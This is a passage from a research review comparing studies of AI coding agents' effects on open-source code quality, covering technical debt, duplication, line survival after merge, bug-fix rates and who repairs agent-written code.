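*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) uses an interrupted time series, which needs no control group. The method fits a trend to the period before an event, extends it forward, and tests whether later values depart from it. If a project's estimated repair time grew by 10 hours a month before the event and 14 hours a month after it, the change in trend would be 4 hours a month. Without controls, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed around the same time.

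In 1,091 open-source Python repositories, Niemeyer and Wessel found that changes in technical debt after projects adopted AI coding tools depended on project size, so an average across all projects would hide opposing changes. Code debt, which usually means problems within individual lines and functions, began to grow faster in small and medium projects but stayed stable in large ones. Architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program depend on one another, fell faster than before in large projects, but design debt increased.

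*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also found little sign of architectural damage. It compared 74 established Java projects that adopted agentic tools with a control group of 77 that did not, counting architectural smells such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Over six months, adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the controls, while the number of smells rose by a statistically insignificant 1.1%. But the confidence interval for smells extends to about +11%, so they may have grown almost as fast as the code.

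### Why the duplication figures disagree

Industry and academic results differ most on duplication. GitClear's latest figure, as reported by LeadDev, is an 81% rise, while matched comparisons by He and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues found changes between −1% and +8%, none significant.

The academic results aren't entirely consistent either. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues divided the agent-first repositories by configuration, they found significant rises in duplication of 15% in one part and 14% in the other, both still far below 81%. The average for the whole group should normally fall between those two figures, yet Agarwal and colleagues had found a rise of only 8%. The re-analysis included only five fewer agent-first repositories, which seems too small a change to explain the gap.

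Much of the remaining gap comes from what each source counts. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. This describes new changes, whereas the academic studies measure duplication across the whole codebase, most of which is usually older. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 5% of them duplicated, and adds 10,000 more:

| Share of new lines that are copies | Duplicated lines afterwards | Density across the codebase |
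|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5,800 | 5.3% |
| 18% | 6,800 | 6.2% |

Copying in new code has more than doubled, but the density of copied code across the whole codebase is only 17% higher than it would have been. An effect of that size is at the upper end of He and colleagues' confidence interval of about −2% to +17%.

The tools also use different thresholds for duplicated code. GitClear counts repeated blocks of five or more lines, but SonarQube, which the academic studies used, usually requires at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (small units of code such as names and symbols). If an agent copies a six-line function into twenty files, GitClear would count every copy, while SonarQube might not count any.

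Matched comparisons also subtract any change that both groups share. Developers on many of the control projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, and He and colleagues say their estimates measure the effect of Cursor relative to existing practice, which already included other AI tools. If AI had increased copying across all open-source projects, a matched comparison would remove most of that increase. GitClear's totals would still include it, along with every other change in how developers worked during those years.

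Finally, the number of duplicated lines can grow without raising their density. Density is also misleading in Larsen and Moghaddam's data, where architectural smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the code grew while the number of smells barely changed.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. But Agarwal and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the quality risks come from structural complexity rather than copying, because their measure misses short copies and their estimates can't rule out a moderate rise in copying.

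### Whether complexity grows faster than the code

Total complexity rises whenever a team adds code, so studies of codebase health need to check whether complexity rose by more than the added code would explain.

Both He and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues adjust for lines of code, so their estimates of 35% to 43% should already exclude the effect of growth. But He and colleagues' second type of model, which also adjusts for code size, gives a much smaller estimate, with Cursor raising complexity by 9% compared with similar projects.

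Part of the gap may come from timing. The second model also holds the previous month's complexity constant, so the 9% is an immediate effect that could build up later. If complexity eventually grows in proportion to code size, the model's coefficients imply a long-run effect of about 11%, still only about a quarter of the main estimate. The same model shows no significant effect of Cursor on warnings once it accounts for code size, which suggests that adopters have more warnings mainly because they have more code.

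Larsen and Moghaddam, by contrast, infer from the Cursor results that each line became slightly worse, since warnings rose by 30% and code by 28.6%. But these percentages can't be used to calculate warnings per line, because the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not in the size of the codebase. If a project of 100,000 lines normally adds 2,000 a month, adding 28.6% more would make it only about 3% larger than expected after six months.

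Complexity seems to have outgrown code most clearly in the editor-first repositories, where it rose by 43% without any increase in lines added. But complexity in this group was already elevated before the repositories adopted the agent. Together, the results make some excess complexity likely, though an excess near 10% is easier to defend than one near 40%.

Even a perfect adjustment for code size could miss some of the harm. If an agent writes 150 lines for a feature that needed only 100, complexity per line may stay the same while complexity per feature rises by half. Developers still have to read and maintain the extra lines. But teams may also use AI to attempt more complicated features, which would raise complexity even if the code were well written. Repository totals can't separate these possibilities because nobody knows what the same team would have written for the same task without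 AI.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to compare agents' code changes with developers' changes for the same tasks. They will give agents descriptions of issues that developers resolved before 2021 and the code as it stood at the time. They published this design before collecting results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The agents won't have access to the project's later history, but their models may have seen the human solutions during training. This could make the agents' changes look more like human work than they would on a new task.

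## How long AI-written lines last after merge

Repository totals can show that a codebase got worse after a team adopted an AI tool, but not whether the AI-written lines are the ones that need rework. Several research groups have therefore followed individual changes after merge to see how long they last. Some found that agent code lasts longer than human code, others found the opposite, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured survival.

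### Survival analysis for lines of code

Survival analysis estimates how long things last when many of them have not yet ended. For code, a line's lifetime starts when a team merges it and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it. Git, the software that stores most repositories' history, can trace a line forward from the merge and show the last commit in which it still exists. The next commit changed or deleted it.

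Most lines are still unchanged when a study ends. These lines are "censored", which means that the researcher knows only that they lasted at least that long. The Kaplan-Meier curve uses this partial information to estimate retention, the share of lines still unmodified after a given time. At each time when a line changes, it multiplies the previous share by:

1 − (lines changed at that time ÷ unmodified lines still under observation)

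Suppose a researcher follows five lines, counting days from each line's merge. Someone changes the first on day 10 and the second on day 30. The third joined the codebase late, so the study ends when it is 20 days old. The other two are still unchanged on day 60. On day 10, one of the five lines changes, so retention falls to 80%. On day 30, one of the three lines still under observation changes, so retention falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Leaving out the censored third line would give 50%, and assuming that it never changes would give 60%.

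Researchers usually compare agent code with human code by fitting a Cox model, which estimates a hazard ratio. If 10 of every 1,000 unmodified human lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 1,000 unmodified agent lines change that day. If 70% of human lines survive a period, a constant hazard ratio of 0.8 implies that about 75% of agent lines do (0.7 to the power 0.8), a difference of only about 5 percentage points.

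### The first test of "disposable" code

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the "disposable code hypothesis", that teams merge agent code quickly and rewrite it soon afterwards. GitClear's report of rising two-week churn had prompted the idea. The researchers tracked 854,139 lines added by 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests from 215 repositories in the AIDev dataset. They followed the lines until the end of 2025, which gave each one at least five months of follow-up. The main analysis covered 648,959 of these lines, excluding third-party code and build output, which projects replace in bulk.

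The study separates Devin, which takes on whole tasks, from four "supervised" agents: GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. With those four, a developer sets the task and checks the result. This division is based on how companies present the products, not on how closely anyone supervised a particular change.

Compared with human code in the same repository, agent code had a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The ratio was 0.76 for supervised agents and 0.95 for Devin, though the interval for Devin included 1. These estimates weight each pull request equally, so one that adds 1,000 lines counts as much as one that adds ten. When every line counted equally, the overall ratio was 0.91 and no difference was statistically significant. Neither weighting supported the hypothesis that agent code is disposable.

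The gap also took months to appear. In the first 14 days the hazard ratio was 1.01, and after 90 days it was 0.65, so a two-week churn figure would not have shown it. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed unmodified for only 0.8 days longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the gap reflects which files agents work on. Test files held 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines but 24.1% of human lines, and people change test code less often. Adjusting for each file's type and history moved the overall hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The typical supervised pull request was merged in June 2025 and the typical human one in April, so the researchers observed them over different months. Among code from the same repository and month, the supervised ratio was 0.96, but few of those groups contained both kinds of code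 and the interval ran from 0.74 to 1.24.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed these lines in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to test how much the answer depends on the method. They built a specification curve by running the analysis with every reasonable combination of method choices and sorting the estimates from lowest to highest. The curve shows whether a result holds across the combinations or only in a few of them.

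The curve includes 88 analyses, 44 for supervised agents and 44 for Devin. The analyses differ in which lines they include, how they track them, what they count as one unit and as a change, and whether they compare code across all repositories or only within each one. The researchers then varied the observation window and the method of calculating uncertainty.

The first row of the table shows an analysis that follows all 644,177 lines left after a slightly stricter filter, counts each line once and compares across repositories. Each later row changes one choice. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

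| Hazard ratio against human code | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting analysis | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72* | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56* |
| Third-party and generated files included | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Only structural changes count | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Comparison within each repository | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | too few | 1.70 |

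Including third-party and generated files makes agent code look far more durable relative to human code than it is. Human pull requests added 96% of the lines in these files, most of them in one bundled file, and projects regenerate such files wholesale. Including them raises the share of human lines that changed during the study from 25.0% to 46.5%.

How long a line appears to last also depends on how it is tracked. Some pipelines check whether the same text is still at the same line number, so inserting one line at the top of a file makes everything below it appear to have changed. The researchers instead followed each line through moves and file renames. When they checked about 300 lines by hand, line-number tracking was right in only 35.9% of the cases where it reported a change, compared with 98.7% for their method. On one sample of lines, switching from their method to line numbers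 moved Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99.

A structural change alters the logic of a function, for example by adding a condition. Edits that leave the logic unchanged, such as renaming a variable or reformatting a line, made up 14.2% of the classifiable changes to Devin's lines but 5.8% of those to human lines. In one project, one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check, and only 17 of those edits counted as structural.

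### How one pull request changes Devin's result

Devin's estimates move so much largely because of one pull request to the open-source project pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and only 4.8% of them changed. The effect on Devin's overall rate is easy to calculate:

| | Lines | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| The pdfme pull request | 36,537 | 4.8% |
| Devin's other 411 pull requests | 51,097 | about 33% |
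| All Devin code | 87,634 | 21.5% |
| Human code | 378,756 | 25.0% |

People changed Devin's lines less often than human lines when the data include the pdfme pull request (hazard ratio 0.90), and more often when that pull request is excluded (1.42). Neither ratio is statistically significant.

This also explains the bottom row of the previous table. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes later pull requests, including the one to pdfme, and removes 61.7% of Devin's lines. To check whether the longer window itself mattered, the researchers kept the same smaller set of pull requests but stopped observing each line after five months. The ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with eight months, so the change came from the difference in the sample rather than the longer window.

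Counting by line reflects the bulk of the code, while counting by pull request reflects a typical contribution. Both are reasonable, but a study of Devin that reports only one is incomplete. The supervised agents' code is less concentrated than Devin's, and their ratio stays below 1 under all three ways of counting.

### Why treating lines as independent misleads

If one commit reformats a file that contains 500 of Devin's lines, all 500 change for the same reason. A standard model counts them as 500 independent changes, which makes its confidence intervals far too narrow. Researchers can correct for this by clustering standard errors by repository, which allows for lines in the same project changing together. The 95% confidence interval for Devin's starting estimate of 0.90 is 0.88 to 0.91 if lines are assumed to be independent and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering.

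The next table counts the verdicts in each set of 22 analyses as "retained longer / no significant difference / modified sooner".

| | Lines treated as independent | Errors clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
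| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

Running many analyses produces some significant results by chance, so the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among pull requests 500 times and re-ran the curve each time. For supervised agents, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "retained longer" verdicts as the real data. For Devin, about a third of the shuffles produced at least as many "modified sooner" verdicts as the three in the real data, so those three are not evidence of a difference. Clustering by pull request gave nine such verdicts, more than chance would explain, but it doesn't account for pull requests in the same project also changing together.

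Supervised agents' code therefore lasts at least as long as human code in these repositories, and probably longer. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot, whose hazard ratio within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95). Codex's ratio was 0.69 in the first study, but rose to 0.83 and was no longer significant when each line was counted once. Cursor and Claude Code contributed too few pull requests to judge. These figures cover only code that passed review, and projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's.

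Nobody knows whether Devin's lines last as long as human-written ones. Only 31 repositories contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference unless people change Devin's lines at less than a third or more than three times the rate for human-written lines, so the comparison could easily miss a true doubling.

### Why other studies reach different answers

Three other studies measure different things from this one. Rahman and colleagues re-ran those three designs and two others on their own data. They call the re-runs approximations because the five original studies used different datasets and time windows and, in two cases, measured different outcomes.

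Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for agents, in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They sampled 1,560 commits for each of five agents and for humans, usually the first commit in a merged pull request, and checked them after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than any agent's commits did. The differences were small, with a Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14, on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every human commit outlasts every agent commit.

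A large commit is less likely to survive with every line unchanged. The median human pull request in the data changed about 60 lines, and the median Claude Code one changed 376. If each line had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit would survive intact 55% of the time and a 376-line commit only 2%. Size can't explain the whole difference, because Codex's pull requests were about as small as human ones and its commits still survived intact less often.

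The short window also matters, because a three-week study would cover only the period in which agents look worse. In the re-analysis, lines from supervised agents and from Devin changed slightly sooner than human lines during the first month, and the curves crossed after 45 to 60 days. In the re-run of this design, which measured lines instead of whole commits, 81.8% of Claude Code's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 88.6% for Devin, 91.7% for humans, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot. When the researchers compared code only within repositories, Copilot was the only agent that differed from humans, and its code lasted longer.

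*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from 26,283 merged pull requests. For each pull request, the study counts later commits to the most-changed file over 90 days and divides by the number of lines the pull request changed. By this measure, no agent had more churn than humans, and Claude Code had by far the least. Its median was 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans.

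Dividing by pull request size could account for nearly all of that tenfold gap. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, and the median human one changed 52. If each had two follow-up commits, the scores would be 0.4 and 3.8 commits per 100 lines. Kraishan found only a negligible difference between the two before dividing by size. The measure also counts any commit to the file, even if it doesn't change the pull request's own lines. In the re-run, Copilot again had less churn than humans, but Claude Code did not. No agent differed significantly from humans once the statistical model accounted for the repository.

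Kraishan also looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change. He found them after 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. The size problem affects these figures less, but he identified reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the same file, so some may have undone somebody else's work. His tests also pool pull requests from different projects, and that kind of comparison proved unreliable for Devin's retention.

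In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured only whether a later pull request fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. They looked for bug-fix pull requests that edited the same file within 30 days, then had a language model judge whether each one repaired the earlier change. In a check against human labels, 90% of the fixes the model identified were correct. Such fixes followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (1.10 to 2.39).

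The higher rate of fixes for agent code doesn't contradict the retention results. Fixes are a small part of all later edits, so agent code could need more of them while its lines change less often overall. In the re-run, 46.0% of human pull requests and 51.7% of Devin's were modified at least in part within 30 days, compared with an extra 1.3 percentage points of fixes for agent code. Within repositories, agent code had slightly lower odds of being modified (odds ratio 0.86, not significant), but the re-run could not test the result on fixes. Xia (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also found similar overall rates of maintenance but more corrective maintenance for agent code.

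### What an untouched line can mean

Long retention is only sometimes a sign of good code. A line can last because it works and other code relies on it. It can also last because nobody uses it, because its bug has not surfaced yet, or because developers are afraid that changing it will break something.

How long a line lasts depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues' first study compared models that predict whether anyone will modify an agent-edited file again. A simple model using only the file's size and its recent number of changes scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model using the words in the code scored 0.70. Survival is stronger evidence of a line's quality in a busy file, because new features keep testing the line. If 50 later commits edit a file and 90 of an agent's 100 lines survive, that is decent evidence that the lines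 were sound. If no one opens the file and all 100 survive, retention is higher but is no evidence of soundness.

Retention can also be higher because a team has failed to clean up. In the re-analysis, people changed 25.0% of human lines and 20.1% of the supervised agents' lines. Deletions of whole files made up 27.8% of the changes to human code but only 15.5% of those to the supervised agents' code. File deletions therefore removed about 7.0% of all human lines and 3.1% of the supervised agents' lines, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the gap in change rates. Some of those deletions may have removed failed features, and others may have been useful cleanup. The longer retention is a good sign if agents' files stayed because they were still useful, but not if they stayed because nobody noticed they were obsolete.

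Fear of changing code is the hardest explanation to detect, because it leaves the line unchanged and would show only in the surrounding code. Developers who don't understand a function may write a second version beside it, or add a special case wherever they call it, so duplication would rise while the original line survived. GitClear reported a fall in edits to year-old code, which fits this explanation but would also fit a growing share of young projects. To tell whether code lasts because it is sound or because developers are afraid to change it, researchers would need to look at tasks that call for changing old code and record whether developers edit it or work around it.

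## Who repairs merged agent code, and why

A developer may change a line to fix a bug, add a feature or tidy its formatting, and only the bug fix suggests that the original code was wrong. Several studies have therefore labelled each later change by its purpose, and some also recorded whether a person or an agent made it. The studies disagree on whether agent code gets more or fewer bug fixes than human code, and on whether agents or people do most of the repairs.

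### Linking each changed line to a purpose

Xia and Miller followed the lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They chose projects with at least ten agent pull requests, ten human pull requests and three months of agent activity.

To find which commit, if any, first changed or deleted each added line, the researchers replayed the later commits in order and updated the line's position as the code around it moved. They checked the result against Git's own record of where each surviving line came from.

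The next step was to label that commit's purpose. A set of rules gave points to purposes such as "bug fix", "feature" or "refactoring", based on the types of file changed, prefixes such as "fix:" and keywords in the first line of the message. The commit was labelled with the purpose that had the most points. If there was a tie or no clear signal, a language model chose a label based on the whole message and the file names. Bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together make up corrective maintenance.

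The table compares agent lines with human lines in the same repository, adjusting for the type of file.

| Reason for the change | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Corrective maintenance | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

The overall difference is not significant, but bug-fixing commits changed agent lines at a rate about 49% higher than human lines. By 180 days after merge, they had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a small absolute gap of 13 lines in every 1,000. Most of this gap opened in the first few weeks. Other kinds of change partly offset it, since formatting commits changed agent lines at about half the rate of human lines and release commits at about a quarter.

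The 49% figure makes the corrective result look stronger than it is. Xia and Miller tested five classes of maintenance, and in the model for that comparison the ratio for corrective changes was 1.46, with an interval starting at 1.02. This result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running five tests. A bug-fixing commit can also change lines that were not faulty. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 15% of bug fixes were mixed with unrelated changes.

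The averages also combine very different projects. In some repositories agent lines lasted much longer than human lines, and in others the reverse was true. Part of this variation was related to how often a project merged changes without review. The study also pools all agents, although Kraishan found that revert rates differed widely between agents.

### Why agent lines survive more often in the raw counts

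When the study ended, 75.8% of agent lines were still unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines. This seems to contradict a hazard ratio above 1, which means that agent lines change sooner, but two features of the data can produce both results.

One factor is that agents became more active during the year, so their lines had spent less time in the codebase when the study ended. Suppose that each month 5% of the remaining human lines and 5.55% of the remaining agent lines change, a ratio of 1.11. If the human lines are eight months old and the agent lines are five months old, 66% of the human lines and 75% of the agent lines will be left, even though the agent lines change faster.

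The other is where the lines are. In this invented example, agents do most of their work in a stable project and people do most of theirs in a busy one:

| | Agent lines | Still unmodified | Human lines | Still unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable project | 800 | 88% | 400 | 90% |
| Busy project | 200 | 45% | 600 | 50% |
| Both projects | 1,000 | 79% | 1,000 | 66% |

Agent-written lines survive slightly less well within each project but much better when the projects are pooled. Xia and Miller's model avoids this reversal by comparing lines only within a repository. It also compares lines at the same age, so its hazard ratio is a better guide than the pooled result to how long agent code lasts.

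### Repairs after a project's share of agent code grows

If agent code needs more repairs, a project should spend more of its time on repairs as agent code accumulates. Xia and Miller tested this with a monthly panel, a dataset with one row per repository per month. They compared the share of each repository's code that agents had written by the end of one month with the share of its commits in the next month that were corrective.

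A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of agent code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit in the next month was corrective (odds ratio 1.08, interval 1.05 to 1.12). In a project where 20% of commits are normally corrective, 8% higher odds would raise that share to about 21.3%. The result was almost the same when the researchers counted only commits by people (odds ratio 1.09), so the increase isn't just agents fixing their own mistakes.

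This association could arise in several ways without agent code causing more bugs. The first is timing. The model adjusts for the number of commits and each repository's usual rate of repairs, but the paper lists no adjustment for calendar month. Agent code accumulated over the year, so if projects also began to fix more bugs for another reason, such as better tools for finding them, the two trends would appear linked.

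Differences between projects could also contribute. The model represents each repository's usual rate with a random intercept, but this removes lasting differences completely only if they are unrelated to the amount of agent code. Projects with many bugs may use agents more, perhaps to help with the backlog. Khosravani and Mockus found agents that commit directly, such as Claude Code, mostly in maintenance work.

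The outcome is also a share of commits, which can rise without any extra repairs. Suppose people make 100 commits a month, 20 of them bug fixes and 80 features. If they hand 30 of the features to an agent, the same 20 bug fixes will make up 29% of their remaining 70 commits, up from 20%. This could explain the result for human commits. To distinguish this effect from a real increase in bugs, researchers would need to look at the number of repairs or the hours spent on them.

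### Files that agents create

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bug fixes. They sampled 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people from the same 100 repositories and the same period, with at most ten of each from any one repository. They collected every later commit to those files until the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history, and labelled the commits with an automatic classifier.

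| Later commits | Agent-created files | Human-created files |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Bug fixes | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |

Feature work was the most common reason for changing agent-created files, while bug fixes were the most common for human-created ones. The two groups contain the same number of files, and the agent-created files received 36% fewer bug-fix commits, so their smaller share of bug fixes isn't just a result of having more feature work.

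Sawada and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the extra feature work. Agents may produce code that runs but doesn't cover everything the project needs, so people have to extend it. Or early adopters of agents may have been concentrating on new features. They also warn that code may get fewer edits because people avoid it or don't use it, rather than because it is good.

Several differences in study design could explain the conflict with Xia and Miller. Sawada and colleagues studied only new files, while Xia and Miller also included lines that agents added to existing files, where changes are perhaps more likely to break something. Xia and Miller adjusted for file type. Sawada and colleagues didn't adjust for a file's role or importance, and people may keep the most critical files for themselves. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex, because it doesn't sign its commits. In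 the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 5.5% of Codex's merged pull requests needed a confirmed repair within 30 days, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot.

A later bug fix to a file is also weak evidence that an earlier change was faulty, because the fix may repair something else in the file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of agent merges were followed within 30 days by a bug-fix pull request that edited one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a later fix that repaired the original change. About four-fifths of the apparent repairs were therefore for something else. They checked human merges in the same way and still found higher odds of repair for agent merges, so their result is better evidence about bugs than a count of fixes per file.

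Their data also suggest that difficult tasks lead to more repairs. Among agent pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, one that took ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. If people and agents take on tasks of different difficulty, a comparison of their repair rates will partly reflect that difference.

### How the labelling method changes the result

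A study of repairs depends on how it labels commits, and commit messages don't reliably show why a change was made. Rahman and colleagues tested how much this matters using the 5,303 commits that changed lines in their survival data. They labelled each commit with keyword rules and with three language models, then compared the results with a person's labels for 618 commits.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The language models scored 0.69 to 0.71, while the keyword rules scored only 0.38. Two people labelling the same commits scored 0.68, so the models agreed with a person about as well as another person would.

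The keyword rules mostly erred by labelling too many commits corrective. They labelled the commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", which referred to a failing style check. Two of the three language models classed it as an improvement to working code. Small mistakes in the rules can also affect agent and human code unequally. In an earlier version of the analysis, the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of preventive changes to agent code to 29.7%, against 18.8% for human code.

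Rahman and colleagues then repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective maintenance on their own data:

| Labels | Corrective hazard ratio, agent against human | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules first | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Language models | 1.37 | 0.14 |

Both rows cover the same lines and commits, but agent code appears to need fewer repairs under one set of labels and more under the other. Neither result is statistically significant. The p-value for the second implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1, which includes both no difference and Xia and Miller's estimate of 1.49.

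This doesn't show that Xia and Miller's labels are wrong. They also apply rules first, but theirs agreed with a person at a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits, so the rules are probably much better than the ones in the re-analysis. Still, 0.94 is well above the agreement between two people in the other study, perhaps because the categories were easier to tell apart or because the person labelling the sample relied on the same cues as the rules. Labelling every commit with a language model would test whether the corrective result holds.

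In the re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues also estimated the share of commits that fixed a defect, correcting for the language models' errors. The estimates were 24.0% for commits changing supervised agents' code, 24.4% for Devin's code and 23.6% for human code. These nearly equal shares are compatible with a hazard ratio of 1.37, because each commit counts once toward the shares, while every line counts toward the hazard ratio. If the bug fixes to agent code were larger, they would change more lines without making up a larger share of commits.

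In the hand-labelled sample, 28.1% of changes to supervised agents' code were corrective, compared with 21.1% of changes to human code. But the gap did not appear when language models classified the 4,155 commits not labelled by hand, so the researchers treat it as a quirk of the sample.

On balance, agent code probably needs somewhat more bug fixes than human code in the same project. The main evidence is Xia and Miller's line-level result and the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed. Both show a gap of about 1.3 percentage points.

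### Who makes the repairs

The studies seem to disagree even more about who maintains agent code. The table gives agents' share of later work, according to what each study counted.

| Study | What it counts | Share by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that changed agent lines | 12.3% |
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to agent-created files | 16.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pull requests that changed Devin's lines within 30 days | 25.5% |
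| Xia and Miller | Agent lines changed in bug fixes | close to half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed repairs of agent pull requests within 30 days | 72.6% |

By the first two counts, people make about 83% to 88% of later edits to agent code. By the last count, agents make most of the confirmed repairs, and the agent that wrote the original change makes 69.6% of them. Both findings can be true because confirmed repairs are a small part of all later work. For example, if agents make 28 of 40 confirmed repairs and 92 of 960 other edits, they make 70% of the repairs but only 12% of all 1,000 edits.

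In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,010 cases in which a later change explicitly mentioned an agent's pull request. The later change's purpose was corrective 68% of the time when an agent made it, compared with 41% when a person did. But people made 1,922 of the references and agents only 88. If the 125 human references labelled in the study are typical, people made about 790 corrective references and agents about 60, so people made more than nine-tenths of them despite their lower rate.

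The share of changes made by agents also depends on the time window. Agents made 24.6% of the commits that changed Devin's lines in the first week, but 14.3% over the whole study, because Devin tends to return to its own code quickly, at a median of 2.8 days after merge. Many of these early changes weren't repairs. Of the 20 that Rahman and colleagues read, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Copilot returned to its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 Copilot changes they read were later maintenance.

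Other choices in the re-analysis made less difference. People did most of the follow-up work whether the researchers counted commits, lines or pull requests. The agents' share was highest, at 29.9%, for pull requests that changed Devin's lines within a week. Counting each pair of original and follow-up pull requests once raises that share to 37.7%. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was nearly always the same agent that had written the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues likewise found that only 3.0% of repairs came from a different agent.

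Their figure of 69.6% may be too high, however, because they could see only some of the repairs people made. They searched for repairs among the agent and human pull requests in AIDev, but the human ones end on June 28, 2025, about a month before the agent ones, so a repair that a person made in July would not appear. Every Copilot merge with a confirmed repair was followed by fewer than 30 days of human pull requests in the data, which may help explain why Copilot seems to have made 95% of the repairs to its own code. For Devin, which had been in use longer, the figure was 72.7%. The search also missed repairs that people committed directly, without a pull request.

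Xia and Miller's result is harder to reconcile with the others. In their data, agents made nearly half of all changes to agent lines, and nearly half of the bug fixes. Xia and Miller count lines instead of commits, but that doesn't explain the difference, since agents made under 10% of the line changes in Rahman and colleagues' data. They also count a commit as an agent's if its message credits one as co-author, but applying that rule to Rahman and colleagues' data raised the agents' share of commits only from 12.3% to 16.3%. The more likely reasons are that Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them until May 2026, five months after Rahman and colleagues' study ended. The figure of 83% to 88% describes code that agents wrote in the first half of 2025, and agents may have taken on more of the maintenance since then.

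None of these counts measures how much human effort the repairs take. A person may spend an hour finding a bug, working out its cause and telling the agent what to change, yet the commit appears under the agent's name. Many of the changes counted as human also involved AI. Khemissi and colleagues report the share of human references made with AI help as 56.6% in one place and 43.4% in another. To find out whether agents reduce maintenance work, researchers would have to record the time people spend finding, requesting and checking repairs, as well as who commits them.

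## Code smells and security flaws left by AI-written changes

Bug-fix commits reveal only the faults that somebody has noticed. A flaw that lets an attacker read private files can stay in a codebase for years because the program otherwise works normally. So researchers also look for such problems directly, usually by running static-analysis tools on AI-written code. A few have attacked the code to prove that a flaw is real, or traced published vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them.

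### Following warnings from a commit to the latest version

Liu and colleagues carried out the largest of these scans, on public repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They collected commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin and scanned the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files each commit changed, leaving out tests and third-party code. They compared scans from before and after each commit to find new issues, then scanned the latest version of the repository to see which of those issues remained. They matched issues by rule and surrounding code so that any that had moved would still count.

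The 302,579 commits introduced 484,366 issues:

| Type | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
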